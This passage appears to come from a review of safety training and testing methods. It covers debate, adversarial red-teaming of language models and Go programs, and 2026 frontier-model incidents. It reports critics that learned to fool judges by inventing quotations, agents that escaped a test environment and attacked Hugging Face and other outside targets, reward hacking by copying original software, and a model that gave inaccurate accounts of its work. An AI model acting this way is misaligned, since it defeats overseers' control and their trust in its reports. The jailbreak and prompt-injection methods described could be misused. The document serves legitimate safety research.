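These results depended on limiting the critic's visible text to 50, 100 or 150 words, with a penalty for going over. In preliminary runs without a limit, the critic wrote longer and longer objections and soon won on almost every problem, because the judge was biased towards longer arguments. Brown-Cohen and Kenton report that the solver's accuracy collapsed. Kenton and colleagues think debate training will probably lead to judge hacking unless developers restrict the players.

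A word limit also makes subtle errors harder to explain, and it did not make the critic honest. In most runs, Kenton and colleagues told the critic to confirm correct solutions, but the reward overrode this instruction, and late in training the critic rarely conceded. It often pointed out steps that the solver really had skipped, but it also quibbled over the wording of problems.

The critic behaved worse with a weaker judge. When the researchers stopped the judge from reasoning privately and limited its verdicts to fewer than 50 words, the critic invented quotations from the solution and wrote in capitals. Letting the solver reply raised accuracy almost to the level the normal judge reached with a single critique. A reply had made no difference with the normal judge.

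Kenton and colleagues compare their results with a concurrent experiment by Wells and colleagues (2026), who also trained a solver and a critic on mathematics with a weaker judge. The solver became more accurate, but the critic learned to win with spurious objections, and judge hacking worsened during training.

The solver's accuracy can rise while the judge gets worse, because the solver learns from the difference in reward between right and wrong solutions. Suppose the judge at first accepts 90 per cent of right solutions and 50 per cent of wrong ones, and a harsher critic lowers these figures to 30 and 5 per cent. If three quarters of the solutions are right, the judge's accuracy falls from 80 to 46 per cent. But a right solution is still six times as likely as a wrong one to be rewarded, so training still favours right answers. If the critic persuaded the judge to reject every solution,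 right and wrong solutions would receive the same reward and the solver would have nothing to learn from.

The two experiments differed in several ways. Wells and colleagues used a Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters and easier problems, most of which the model could already solve. Kenton and colleagues believe this is why Wells and colleagues artificially weakened the model by limiting its reasoning to 768 tokens, or roughly 600 words. The problems Kenton and colleagues used left more room for both the solver and the critic to improve. However, their critic also took over before they limited its length, so harder problems alone cannot explain why debate worked better in their experiment.

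It's also unclear how much the critic needs to learn. In preliminary tests by Kenton and colleagues, using a frozen critic was no better than using none. They cite contrary evidence from Gould and colleagues (2026), who approximated training by selecting the best of several attempts. In that study, adding a critic improved accuracy, but optimising the critic as well added little.

The judge may limit what a better critic could achieve. When Kenton and colleagues trained a critic using the true answers, it learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones but was slow to learn to convince the judge.

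A protocol with theoretical guarantees may still fail in practice. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou trained language models on the prover-estimator protocol and reported misaligned incentives, even though they had designed the rewards to match the theory's assumptions.

### What makes a judge easy to hack

A model trained against a judge can learn to fool the judge faster than it learns mathematics. Kenton and colleagues repeated their experiment with a fifth of the training problems. When the reward was based on true answers, the solver did much worse on new problems than it had after training on the full set. The drop was smaller when the reward was the judge's verdict. They infer that judge hacking generalises more easily than mathematical skill. A phrase that fools the judge may work on any problem, while a method for solving cubic equations helps with only a few.

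Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, asks whether a judge's own quality matters more than its ability relative to the solver. The October preprint covers 12 pairings of small solvers and frozen judges on grade-school mathematics, without critics. Wang measures a judge's quality by its AUC, the probability that it scores a random right answer above a random wrong one. The fooled fraction is how far the judge's rate of accepting wrong answers has moved from its starting level towards 100 per cent.

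The table shows five judges paired with the same solver, which has half a billion parameters and answered 33 per cent of test problems correctly before training.

| Judge | AUC before training | Answers accepted, before and after | Solver's accuracy after | Fooled fraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | 0.74 | 68% to 100% | 9% | 0.98 |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 0.84 | 57% to 91% | 25% | 0.82 |
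| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 0.89 | 47% to 58% | 33% | 0.37 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 0.84 | 60% to 88% | 30% | 0.67 |
| OLMo-2, 7 billion | 0.83 | 59% to 94% | 21% | 0.85 |

Training against a judge did not raise average accuracy by more than 4 percentage points in any of the 12 pairings. When the reward came from the true answers instead, a larger solver gained 5.4 points, so the training method could work for that solver. The wrong answers that fooled the judges were mostly fluent solutions with ordinary mistakes. In one, the solver correctly worked out that three people had drawn 5, 8 and 28 pictures, then added them up to 31 instead of 41, and the best judge accepted the answer.

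Better judges were fooled less deeply, with a rank correlation of −0.69 between AUC and the fooled fraction. The judge's advantage over the solver seemed to matter less. In one comparison, the pairing where the judge had the larger advantage reached the main threshold for hacking 3.5 times sooner. But Wang notes that 12 pairings are too few to separate the two explanations statistically. Only one judge was smaller than its solver, and it solved the problems about as well as the solver did, so the study barely tests the situation that concerned Kenton and colleagues.

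Wang, the sole author, discloses directing the work and checking the results, while the AI model Claude Opus 5.5 performed all the computations and wrote the manuscript. Wang fixed many of the comparisons in advance and reports deviations from the plan, which makes the findings more credible. The findings still need replication with larger models, especially since each pairing had only two to four runs.

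### Training the judge as well

Retraining a judge can teach it to reject arguments that fooled it before. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI alternated between training a small verifier and a larger prover. The verifier learned from right and wrong solutions to grade-school problems, labelled using the true answers. The prover then earned reward for convincing the verifier, with right solutions when instructed to be helpful and with wrong ones when instructed to be sneaky. For example, if wrong solutions containing the phrase "verified twice" fooled the verifier in one round, it would train on them in the next, labelled as wrong.

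The verifier became harder to fool over successive rounds. People working under time pressure got better at checking the helpful solutions but worse at spotting errors in the sneaky ones. The helpful prover solved fewer problems than a model trained only to be correct, and Kirchner and colleagues call this drop in performance a legibility tax. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) reports avoiding the tax by training one model to solve the problem and another to translate the solution into a form that is easier to check.

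But Kirchner and colleagues needed correct answers to train both players, and developers don't have those answers for the questions where they most need a judge.

### Questions without checkable answers

Kenton and colleagues chose mathematics because it let them see when the judge was wrong. Tasks such as writing maintainable code or doing open-ended research have no answer key, and the researchers warn that a judge may find it much harder on such tasks to distinguish a sound argument from a merely persuasive one. Their mathematics experiment may have been harder than necessary, however, because the judge had to rule on the final answer. Finding a flaw in the reasoning did not show whether that answer was correct, so the judge sometimes had to work it out for itself.

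A developer would also have trouble setting the rules of the debate. The researchers could measure accuracy, so they knew it had collapsed without word limits. On an open-ended task, a critic that wins every debate would be an obvious warning, but a solver that slowly learns to fool the judge would look like one that is improving.

Brown-Cohen and Kenton suggest using a stronger model that plays no part in training as a substitute for the truth. This would catch tricks that work only on the weaker judge, but the stronger model may share some of the weaker judge's blind spots. Wang cites a 2026 study in which Yixin Liu and colleagues trained models on tasks without checkable answers. When the judges used in training reasoned before deciding, the trained models scored well with a stronger judge, partly because they had learned to produce adversarial outputs that fooled both judges.

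Experts could instead grade a random sample of answers during training. A developer would need about 330 graded answers from each stage to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall from 75 to 65 per cent. To have the same chance of detecting the difference between debate's peak of 74.7 per cent and the 72.6 per cent reached without a critic, the developer would need about 6,800 graded answers from each model. Expert grading could therefore detect a large fall, but would usually be too expensive to confirm an improvement as small as the one in mathematics.

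Brown-Cohen and Kenton mainly hope that debate will stop models from learning a general habit of cheating when training rewards it. The experiment measured mathematical accuracy, which is only indirect evidence about such habits. In one test, the researchers instructed the solver to give wrong answers, and training overrode the instruction with or without a critic. A solver that has stopped impersonating the judge in mathematics might still write false test reports as a coding assistant if the judge there has a different blind spot.

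## Training an attacker and a defender against each other

In debate training, the critic can only attack answers to the questions it is given. If the training tasks never include a project with very slow tests, the critic cannot show how the coding assistant behaves on one. An attacker that writes the tasks can include such projects, and the assistant can then learn from its failures on them.

Researchers write adversarial training as a min-max problem:

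min_θ max_x *L*(θ, *x*)

Here *x* is an input, θ is the defender's weights, and *L* is the loss, a number that rises as the defender's response gets worse. The attacker looks for the input with the highest loss, and the training algorithm then changes the weights to lower the loss on that input. Ordinary training instead lowers the average loss over a sample. Fixing the coding assistant's slow-project fault lowers the failure rate on slow projects from 50 per cent to zero, but it lowers the average failure rate by only 1 in 10,000, so the fault hardly affects ordinary training.

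An attacker can't search every input, so it may miss the one that causes the highest loss. If the highest loss it finds is low, either the defender is robust or the attacker is weak.

The process gives the developer a more robust defender and a set of inputs that made earlier versions of it fail. The developer has to rerun those inputs on the final version to see which still make it fail.

*Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability* (2022) describes an early attempt by Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, to avoid even a single catastrophic failure in use. The researchers trained a classifier to detect story continuations that involved injury, and used it to filter the output of a story-writing model. People then tried to write examples that the classifier would miss, some unaided and some with software that helped them rewrite text. A program also paraphrased earlier successes.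 The researchers trained the classifier on the resulting examples and repeated the cycle. People did much of the searching, which more recent systems give to a second model or to the defender itself.

### Three systems for language models

In Self-RedTeam, Liu and colleagues use one model as both attacker and defender. Each round starts with a seed request. A harmful seed might ask for a program that deletes government files, and a harmless one for a program that reads public government files. The attacker rewrites the harmful seed to look innocent or the harmless one to look suspicious. The defender answers the rewritten request without seeing the attacker's private reasoning. Liu and colleagues' equilibrium theorem applies to an idealised version of this game.

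A judge model called WildGuard decides whether the request is harmful, whether the answer is harmful, and whether the answer is a refusal. The defender gains reward for giving harmless answers, refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones, and loses reward for doing the opposite. The attacker's reward for each outcome is the defender's with the sign reversed, so this part of the game is zero-sum. The attacker also gets a bonus if a harmful seed stays harmful or a harmless one stays harmless.

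Without harmless seeds, the defender could win by refusing everything. Liu and colleagues also tested another safety method, LLM-LAT, which almost eliminated harmful answers from a Llama model. But the share of harmless requests that the model answered fell from 92.4 to 0.4 per cent on XSTest, which contains harmless requests that look harmful, such as a question about how to kill a process on a Linux computer.

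In *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2026) present AdvGame, a method developed at Meta that uses separate models for the attacker and the defender. They argue that a model able to write harmful attacks when asked is unsafe as a defender. Sharing weights between the two can also make the attacker less effective, because a model that learns to refuse harmful requests may also refuse to write attacks.

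AdvGame rewards the attacker only when the defender makes specific mistakes. Under a zero-sum reward, the attacker could win by making the defender produce gibberish, which teaches the defender little about real attacks. In AdvGame, the attacker is rewarded if the defender fully answers a harmful seed prompt or avoids answering a harmless one. Gibberish earns neither player much. The judge picks the better of two responses instead of scoring each one, because judge models are more reliable at comparing responses than at scoring them. An attack that changes the meaning of its seed always loses to one that preserves it.

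The third system is Microsoft's AdvGRPO, which Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues describe in *Learning to Attack and Defend* (June 2026). They first train the attacker alone, then alternate between training the attacker and the defender, switching every ten steps. GPT-4.1 judges how far the defender's answer achieves the harmful goal, on a scale from 0 to 1. The attacker receives this score, *A*, and a second score for writing a coherent prompt that keeps to the goal. The defender receives 1 − *A* on harmful goals and a helpfulness score on harmless requests. The algorithm normalises each kind of score separately before combining them, so that a score with little variation still has an effect.

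All three studies trained Qwen2.5-7B as a defender. The table gives its results before and after training. WildJailbreak contains disguised harmful requests and harmless ones that resemble them, and DAN is a set of jailbreak prompts named after the phrase "Do Anything Now".

| System | Attack success, HarmBench | Attack success, WildJailbreak | Attack success, DAN | Harmless requests answered, WildJailbreak | Harmless requests answered, XSTest |
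|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-RedTeam | 27.8% to 16.1% | 86.4% to 48.9% | 39.0% to 22.2% | 99.2% to 97.9% | 94.8% to 96.0% |
| AdvGame | 31.6% to 4.7% | 69.6% to 8.5% | 36.3% to 10.3% | 100% to 94.4% | 82.4% to 81.2% |
| AdvGRPO, 7B attacker | 18.8% to 8.1% | 85.9% to 31.7% | 39.3% to 25.7% | 99.2% to 95.6% | 95.6% to 95.6% |
| AdvGRPO, 14B attacker | 18.8% to 4.7% | 85.9% to 21.2% | 39.3% to 24.0% | 99.2% to 88.8% | 95.6% to 93.6% |

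All three systems made the model much harder to attack, but the figures in the table are not comparable enough to rank them precisely. Before training, the same model fails on 18.8 to 31.6 per cent of HarmBench prompts depending on the study, probably because the studies used different judges. Bullwinkel and colleagues compare their results with figures copied from the AdvGame study and conclude that their defender answers more of the harmless XSTest requests, but most of that gap existed before any training. Training lowered the XSTest score by 1.2 points in AdvGame and by between 0 and 2.0 points in AdvGRPO. AdvGame's large gain on WildJailbreak may be partly because its training seeds came from the same collection, whereas AdvGRPO's harmful goals came from AdvBench.

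The increase in refusals also depends on the model. When Paulus and colleagues applied AdvGame to Llama-3.1-8B, the share of harmless WildJailbreak requests that it answered fell from 98.8 to 69.9 per cent. Attack success on DAN fell only slightly, from 49.3 to 42.0 per cent.

Only part of the defender's improvement in AdvGame came from competition. In one test, Paulus and colleagues trained the attacker only to produce output in the right format, so it never got better at attacking. The defender's failure rate on WildJailbreak still fell from 69.6 to 16.6 per cent, compared with 8.5 per cent when it trained against an attacker that learned. On HarmBench the two failure rates were almost equal, at 5.1 and 4.7 per cent. The choice of judge mattered more. When the judge scored answers one at a time instead of comparing them, the failure rate on WildJailbreak was 30.8 per cent, although the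 rewards recorded during validation looked better. Paulus and colleagues suspect that single scores are easier to exploit.

In Self-RedTeam, too, the benefit of a learning attacker depended on the test. Liu and colleagues compared self-play with training a 14-billion-parameter defender on a fixed set of attacks. The failure rate on WildJailbreak was 37.2 per cent with self-play and 50.5 per cent with fixed attacks. On DAN the two rates were nearly the same, at 10.6 and 10.4 per cent.

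### Attackers that repeat one trick

An attacker trained against a defender that never changes tends to settle on whatever works first. Suppose it has two tactics, which succeed 60 and 50 per cent of the time. It starts by using them equally often, and each update raises the odds of using the better one by 2 per cent. After 350 updates, it will use the other tactic only about once in 1,000 attempts, even though it still works half the time. A defender that was also training would have learned to resist the first tactic by then, so the second would earn more reward.

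Liu and colleagues found that an attacker trained through self-play used more varied tactics than one trained alone. They had GPT-4o sort the attacks into 35 tactics. A single tactic accounted for 86.3 per cent of the lone attacker's attacks, while none accounted for more than 30 per cent of the self-play attacker's. Even when the seeds covered many subjects, the lone attacker kept producing requests about disinformation campaigns. The self-play attacker's range was still far from exhaustive. Its effective number of tactics, which gives little weight to rare ones, was 4.6, compared with 1.9 for the lone attacker.

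Training the defender alongside the attacker does not always keep the attacks varied, however. In AdvGRPO, the attacker came to rely on a narrow set of framings, and Bullwinkel and colleagues think this may be why their defender remained weak on DAN. They tried two techniques that keep a model's choice of words from becoming too predictable. One slightly increased variety but was hard to tune, and the other left the dominant strategy unchanged. An attacker can word the same trick in many ways, so more random wording does not necessarily lead to different strategies.

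*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (He, Wang and colleagues, June 2026) shows that training an AI agent on repetitive attacks can fail to protect it against different ones. The researchers used reinforcement learning to train an attacker that writes prompt injections for an agent based on the small model Qwen3-4B. They then added the successful attacks to the agent's training data, but these were mostly variations on two templates. The agent became better at resisting similar attacks, but the success rate of one family of attacks it had not seen rose from 25.7 to 30.7 per cent. A search program that adapted to the retrained agent succeeded 40.0 per cent of the time.

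Such training helped somewhat, according to He and colleagues' own figures, although they call it brittle. The average success rate of unseen fixed attacks fell from 33.3 to 19.6 per cent, and the adaptive search had succeeded 57.5 per cent of the time before the extra training. The rise on the one family is small enough that it could be due to chance. The training also made the agent considerably worse at its ordinary tasks, with its completion rate falling from 61.9 to 49.5 per cent.

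Their remedy is to reward the attacker for new strategies. A language model summarises how each attack works, and the attack earns a higher reward if an algorithm finds that no combination of known strategies explains it well. In a trial over five phases, the researchers trained a new defender on the attacks from each phase and tested it on an unseen kind of attack. With the reward, the success rate of the unseen attacks fell from 50 to 20 per cent. Without it, the rate rose from 20 to 25 per cent. The two final figures are close, so the trial is only modest evidence that the reward helps. In the full system, which also trains the agent to check each action against the user's request, each of six adaptive attacks succeeded less than 10 per cent of the time.

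### Why a stronger attacker helps

AdvGRPO's defender was more robust after training against the 14-billion-parameter attacker than against the 7-billion one. The algorithm compares several attempts at the same task, and each attempt's advantage depends on how far its reward is above or below the group's average. If every attempt gets the same reward, the defender learns nothing from that group. Suppose the defender makes eight attempts, each of which either fails or succeeds. About 8 per cent of groups contain a failure if the attacker succeeds 1 per cent of the time, compared with 90 per cent if it succeeds 25 per cent of the time.

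Bullwinkel and colleagues found that if both models start untrained, the defender soon dominates, because deflecting weak attacks is easier than inventing new ones. They therefore trained the attacker first. Without this step, the defender's average failure rate on WildJailbreak was 32.1 per cent, compared with 21.8 per cent with it. But results without it varied so much among the three training runs that the averages alone can't establish the benefit.

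Removing a model's safety training so that it no longer refuses to write attacks does not by itself make it a strong attacker. Bullwinkel and colleagues tried models that other researchers had altered in this way. One based on Llama-3.1-8B succeeded against GPT-4.1 on 14 per cent of HarmBench goals, compared with 79.5 per cent for their trained 14-billion-parameter attacker, using a single message in each case.

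The defender trained against the stronger attacker was also more cautious, answering 88.8 per cent of harmless WildJailbreak requests, compared with 95.6 per cent after training against the weaker attacker. Some of its added robustness may therefore come from a greater readiness to refuse. Two attackers are also too few to show how far robustness would keep rising with the attacker's strength.

### Go programs that lose to bad players

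When competitive training gives disappointing results with language models, the cause may be the judge, the defender's limited ability or the reward. Most of these explanations don't apply to Go, because the rules determine the winner, the game is zero-sum, and the best programs play far better than any person. Those programs also learned through self-play, so if this kind of training removes blind spots anywhere, it should do so in Go.

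In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained an adversary to beat a frozen copy of KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. The adversary could query KataGo's network but not read its weights, and in a game it could only place stones or pass, like any other player.

Their first adversary tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. It won 99.9 per cent of games against KataGo playing without search, that is, without looking ahead. Training it took 0.13 per cent as much computation as training KataGo. The researchers then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing early, and trained a second adversary against the patched program.

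The second adversary gets KataGo to build a ring-shaped group of stones, then surrounds and captures the group. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99 per cent for most of the game, often until one move before the capture. The adversary won 97.3 per cent of 1,000 games when KataGo searched 4,096 positions per move, a setting at which KataGo is much stronger than the best human players. When KataGo searched 10 million positions per move, the adversary still won 72 per cent of 50 games.

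The adversary otherwise plays so badly that it loses to human amateurs. But one of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the trick from its games and beat a top-ranked KataGo program on a public server more than 90 per cent of the time. He could win even after giving the program a nine-stone head start. By contrast, Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, needed a two-stone head start to win a match against KataGo by ordinary play in July 2026, according to The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026).

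The developer of KataGo responded by starting a small share of KataGo's self-play games, at first 0.08 per cent, from positions with such rings. According to the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, the May 2023 version of KataGo, trained this way, beat the original adversary in 94.1 per cent of 2,000 games without any search. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further against the new version, and the adversary won 47 per cent of games when KataGo searched 4,096 positions per move.

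In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) continued this contest against later versions of KataGo and tried two other defences. In one, they alternated between training an attacker and a defender for nine rounds. In the other, they built a new program on a transformer, a different type of neural network, in case KataGo's network design was causing the weakness. The table shows how often freshly trained adversaries won. The 27 per cent figure comes from *Beyond the Board*, a summary by the research institute FAR.AI.

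| Program attacked | Adversary's wins | Positions the program searched per move |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022, no special training | 97% | 4,096 |
| KataGo, May 2023, trained on ring positions | 47% | 4,096 |
| KataGo, December 2023, more of the same training | 65% | 4,096 |
| KataGo, December 2023, more of the same training | 27% | 65,536 |
| KataGo, May 2024, with newer attacks added | 56% | 65,536 |
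| KataGo after nine rounds against an attacker | 42% | 65,536 |
| Transformer program | 78% | 65,536 |

All of these adversaries used some version of the ring. Another adversary found a different weakness in the December 2023 version of KataGo and got it to give away two stones for no reason. This adversary won 91 per cent of games when KataGo searched 512 positions per move, which is more than enough for superhuman play.

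Tseng and colleagues suggest that self-play may cause this weakness, because a program that only plays its equal may explore too little. A copy of KataGo misjudges rings just as KataGo does, so nothing in self-play leads it to steer the game towards one. Related models in a debate can likewise share errors that neither will point out. Other Go programs trained in similar ways had the same weakness. The adversary beat one in 6.1 per cent of games and another in 3.5 per cent, without having trained against either.

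The defences made KataGo harder to beat, especially when it searched more positions. Wang and colleagues think much more training of this kind might make attacks impractical to find. The attackers also had advantages that a system's owner might deny them, such as unlimited practice against a program that never changed.

These studies don't report comparable win rates for 2026 versions. In August 2026, the Chinese champion Ke Jie said in a livestream that people can beat the best Go programs by playing as if they were stupid, according to 凤凰网's *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (2026). His claim is anecdotal but fits the earlier results.

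### What beating a training partner proves

The nine-round experiment shows that a defender can beat the attackers it trained against and still lose often to a new one. With a modest amount of search, the final defender beat all eight attackers it had trained against, losing only a few per cent of games. One more round of training produced an attacker that won 42 per cent of games against it, even when the defender searched 65,536 positions per move. This attacker's total training used about a quarter as much computation as the defender's.

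The eighth attacker's failure was weak evidence of safety by Kaur's likelihood ratio, because the defender it faced was still very vulnerable. Failure by an attacker that has settled on one trick is also weak evidence. Once the defender has learned to resist that trick, the attacker will fail whether or not the defender has other weaknesses.

Paulus and colleagues tested their Qwen defender against attacks that had played no part in its training, with mixed results. The defence carried over well to PAIR, which repeatedly rewrites a prompt in ordinary language. PAIR's success rate was 45.0 per cent on the original model and 7.2 per cent on the trained one. The success rate of AdvGame's own attacker, given ten tries per request, fell by a similar proportion, from 55.6 to 11.3 per cent. That attacker had trained only on readable text, and the defence carried over less well to GCG, a gradient-based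 attack that often produces unreadable strings. GCG's success rate fell from 61.6 to 25.3 per cent.

Self-RedTeam's attacker sent a single message per round. When Liu and colleagues tested the 7-billion-parameter defender with X-Teaming, which plans an attack over a whole conversation, the attack's success rate fell only from 88 to 80 per cent. A developer who checked only the defender's results against the attacker it trained with would have missed this weakness.

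An independent attacker should therefore differ from the training partner in more than its random seed. Suppose competitive training has taught the coding assistant to report a timeout as a timeout. The training partner, which has only ever made tests slow, no longer wins. A separate tester might try a test run that stops because the computer has run out of memory. A programmer would see the two cases as nearly the same, since the tests never finished in either, but the assistant may have learned only the first. Similarly, Tseng and colleagues found that people could easily see that the ring attacks in Go belonged together, while KataGo had to learn each variation separately. This is a good reason to include people among the independent attackers.

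The attacker also stops being an independent test once the developer trains on the attacks it finds. In February 2024, KataGo's developer added positions from two of the new adversaries to the training data. Tseng and colleagues then had to train another adversary to test the updated KataGo, and it won 56 per cent of its games. Repeating this process is computationally demanding, because finding attacks takes more computation than learning to resist them. In the nine-round experiment, the attackers used 18 times as much computation as the defenders.

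Even an independent attacker can fail against a vulnerable model. Tseng and colleagues trained one against the final defender from the nine rounds, starting from an early adversary and using none of the intermediate defenders. It won 81 per cent of games when the defender searched 512 positions per move, but only 4 per cent at 4,096, and further training did not help. The ninth attacker won 42 per cent of its games even when the defender searched 16 times as many positions, so a developer who relied on the independent attacker alone might have wrongly concluded that more search made the defender nearly safe.

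## What testing caught and missed in frontier models

A company deciding whether to release a frontier model has only its test results and its own judgement to go on, without the clear winner that a game of Go produces. In 2026, OpenAI and the UK's AISI published detailed accounts of their tests that can be compared with what the models did.

### The July intrusion

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), most of the activity came from a research model for internal use only.

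The agents were working on ExploitGym, an evaluation that measures whether a model can exploit flaws in software. OpenAI ran it with safeguards switched off to learn the most the models could do. ExploitGym did not test whether a model would attack systems outside its task, and OpenAI built an evaluation for that only after the incident.

The table compares the state of five protections during the test with what OpenAI reported about them in its blog post and technical report.

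| Protection | During the evaluations | OpenAI's later account |
|---|---|---|
| Isolated environment | In place and tested, but agents exploited unknown flaws | OpenAI is adding overlapping, independent controls |
| Production instructions and software around the model | Absent | In preliminary experiments, they could cut attacks on outside infrastructure more than 100-fold |
| Second model reviewing risky actions | Absent | It would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run tested |
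| Monitoring of the agents' written reasoning | Absent | The current monitor would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach |
| Staff response to alerts | Responders advised on 27 June that the evaluation need not stop | OpenAI is writing clearer rules on who must act and who can stop a run |

Hindsight weakens the claim about monitoring, because OpenAI had already improved its monitor's ability to recognise this kind of behaviour by studying the incident. The monitor's detection rate on an unfamiliar failure may be much lower.

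OpenAI had also seen parts of the problem earlier. In late May, one of its teams noticed an agent using an improvised message board and agents reaching the internet without permission. The 27 June alert led responders to an ExploitGym run. After an outage in early July, OpenAI took the affected service offline but resumed the evaluations on 7 July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several warnings that the company missed or failed to act on. The search for failures had partly worked, but the leaders who handled the July outage did not know what the earlier observations meant.

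The fault lay in both the environment and the model. ExploitGym's 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, some of which may have been impossible. These tasks made up 22 per cent of the evaluation but 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as any other. But some agents saw what the others were doing and refused to join in, so these tasks did not force agents to take part.

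In one training exercise, an agent was supposed to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original, but it found a way to copy the original and received a high reward. OpenAI's later review found that this kind of cheating became more common during a training run that contributed to the research model. According to the news site CyberScoop, OpenAI concluded that the incident was as much a failure of alignment as of security.

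Nobody would have learned any of this from the evaluation's scores. Most of the agents already had the correct answer but kept attacking because they believed that the grader also checked how they had found it. OpenAI's version of the grader did not check this.

METR, an organisation that evaluates frontier models, and Redwood Research investigated independently. METR's August 2026 report found that about 1,200 agents had used the message board and about 700 had joined the attack. However, Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked the two organisations to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July. The evidence about May and June therefore comes mainly from OpenAI, although it matters most for understanding why the warnings failed.

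### Incidents are hard to turn into rates

On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations during misconfigured evaluations dating back to April, according to a July report by Anadolu Agency. The misconfiguration helps explain how the models reached real systems, but a model that stays within its task can operate safely despite some mistakes in the test setup.

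In AISI's own incident, from 25 to 28 July, agents took unauthorised action against real people or organisations on the internet in 10 of 122 runs of a cybersecurity evaluation involving several models. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, whose cyber safeguards were off. CyberScoop reports that unusual data transfers revealed the activity. None of the attempts succeeded, according to the technical paper that the programmer Simon Willison quotes, and it is uncertain how far the model understood that its targets were real. AISI's October follow-up, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, treated the model's behaviour as a problem in its own right.

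Ten runs out of 122 is 8 per cent. This is not the failure rate of Mythos 5, because several models shared the 122 runs, and it is an even poorer guide to how often Mythos 5 misbehaves for customers. Most incidents are reported without the total number of runs, although three breaches in 30 runs would raise different concerns from three in 3 million. METR's figure of 700 out of 1,200 does include a total, but it covers only agents that had already found the message board.

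Incidents also lack a comparison group. To learn how many failures testing prevents, researchers would need similar frontier models that nobody had tested, and no developer will supply them. Disclosure counts aren't a reliable way to compare developers either, because a company that searches its records thoroughly will find more to disclose. The July incidents show that these evaluations were not safely contained, but they don't show what share of dangerous failures testing catches.

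### Two tests of one model

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September and concluded that it was better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol. Much of the evidence in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) comes from a simulated deployment like the one Williams and colleagues used. OpenAI took 54,218 tasks that its employees had given to Codex, its coding agent, and had both models continue each one from the same point. Another model simulated the software tools' responses.

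A monitor flagged actions that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to. In one case, Astra added an exception to a safeguard that allowed software to go live only after it had been merged into the main version of the code. Astra received 34 flags of this severity or higher, about 1 per 1,600 tasks, and Sol received 73. Neither model received a flag at the highest level, which is for actions that are part of a broader misaligned plan. By the rule of three, such actions could still occur in up to 1 task in 18,000.

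Before Astra's release, AISI tested it in an unusual simulated situation, a difficult hacking challenge in which earlier attempts had failed and internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Astra attacked targets outside the challenge in 60 of 499 runs. When AISI changed the rules to forbid internet use more explicitly, Astra did so in 2 of 500 runs.

AISI's post of 28 September adds that Astra did this more often than earlier OpenAI models. The Next Web's report on the post gives rates of 29.2 per cent for Astra and 6.3 per cent for Sol, with OpenAI's cyber classifiers off. Astra's rate is higher than in the system card, presumably because the set-up or the scoring differed. Astra therefore looked more than four times as dangerous as Sol in AISI's simulation, although it had looked about twice as safe in OpenAI's.

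These results are compatible because OpenAI's employees rarely ask Codex to solve a hacking challenge that looks impossible. An average over their requests gives such challenges almost no weight, much as an average over ordinary projects hides the coding assistant's trouble with slow tests. "Better aligned" is therefore too broad a description of what OpenAI measured.

Slightly stricter wording cut the attack rate in AISI's test thirtyfold. If AISI had tried only that wording, and only 100 times, it would have had about a two in three chance of seeing no attacks. In a subset of runs chosen because they were likely to produce attacks, Astra's reasoning always addressed what was in scope, so ignorance of the rules doesn't explain the attacks.

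AISI caught this problem before release. OpenAI reported the findings in the system card and released Astra with extra monitoring of its tool use, judging that the model and its safeguards together were good enough.

### The release that OpenAI called off

OpenAI, however, dropped the next version's planned October launch after internal tests, according to *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026). GPT-6.1 Astra sometimes gave an inaccurate account of what it had done, the same fault as the coding assistant but in a far more capable system. It also went beyond its authorised tasks without checking back. Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* reports that it did worse than the previous version on two safety evaluations. The original Wall Street Journal report did not name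 either evaluation.

A test can show that a model is worse than its predecessor without accurately estimating how often either fails in ordinary use. If the test provokes failures ten times as often as ordinary use in both models, the worse model will still fail more often. The comparison can justify holding back a release even when nobody knows how often users would have encountered the fault.

The fault seems to have been in the model. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests* reports that GPT-6.1 had become better at finishing complex tasks and less likely to give up early. OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said it was hard to make an agent push through obstacles and still respect its limits. That would fit the July incident, in which persistence on unsolved tasks led agents to exceed their limits, but OpenAI has not yet established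 the cause of the regression.

This is the best recent example of testing that changed a decision, but it is a fairly easy case because OpenAI already knew what to look for. After July, it had promised more evaluations of deception and unauthorised actions, the same faults it reported in GPT-6.1.

### When a model recognises the test

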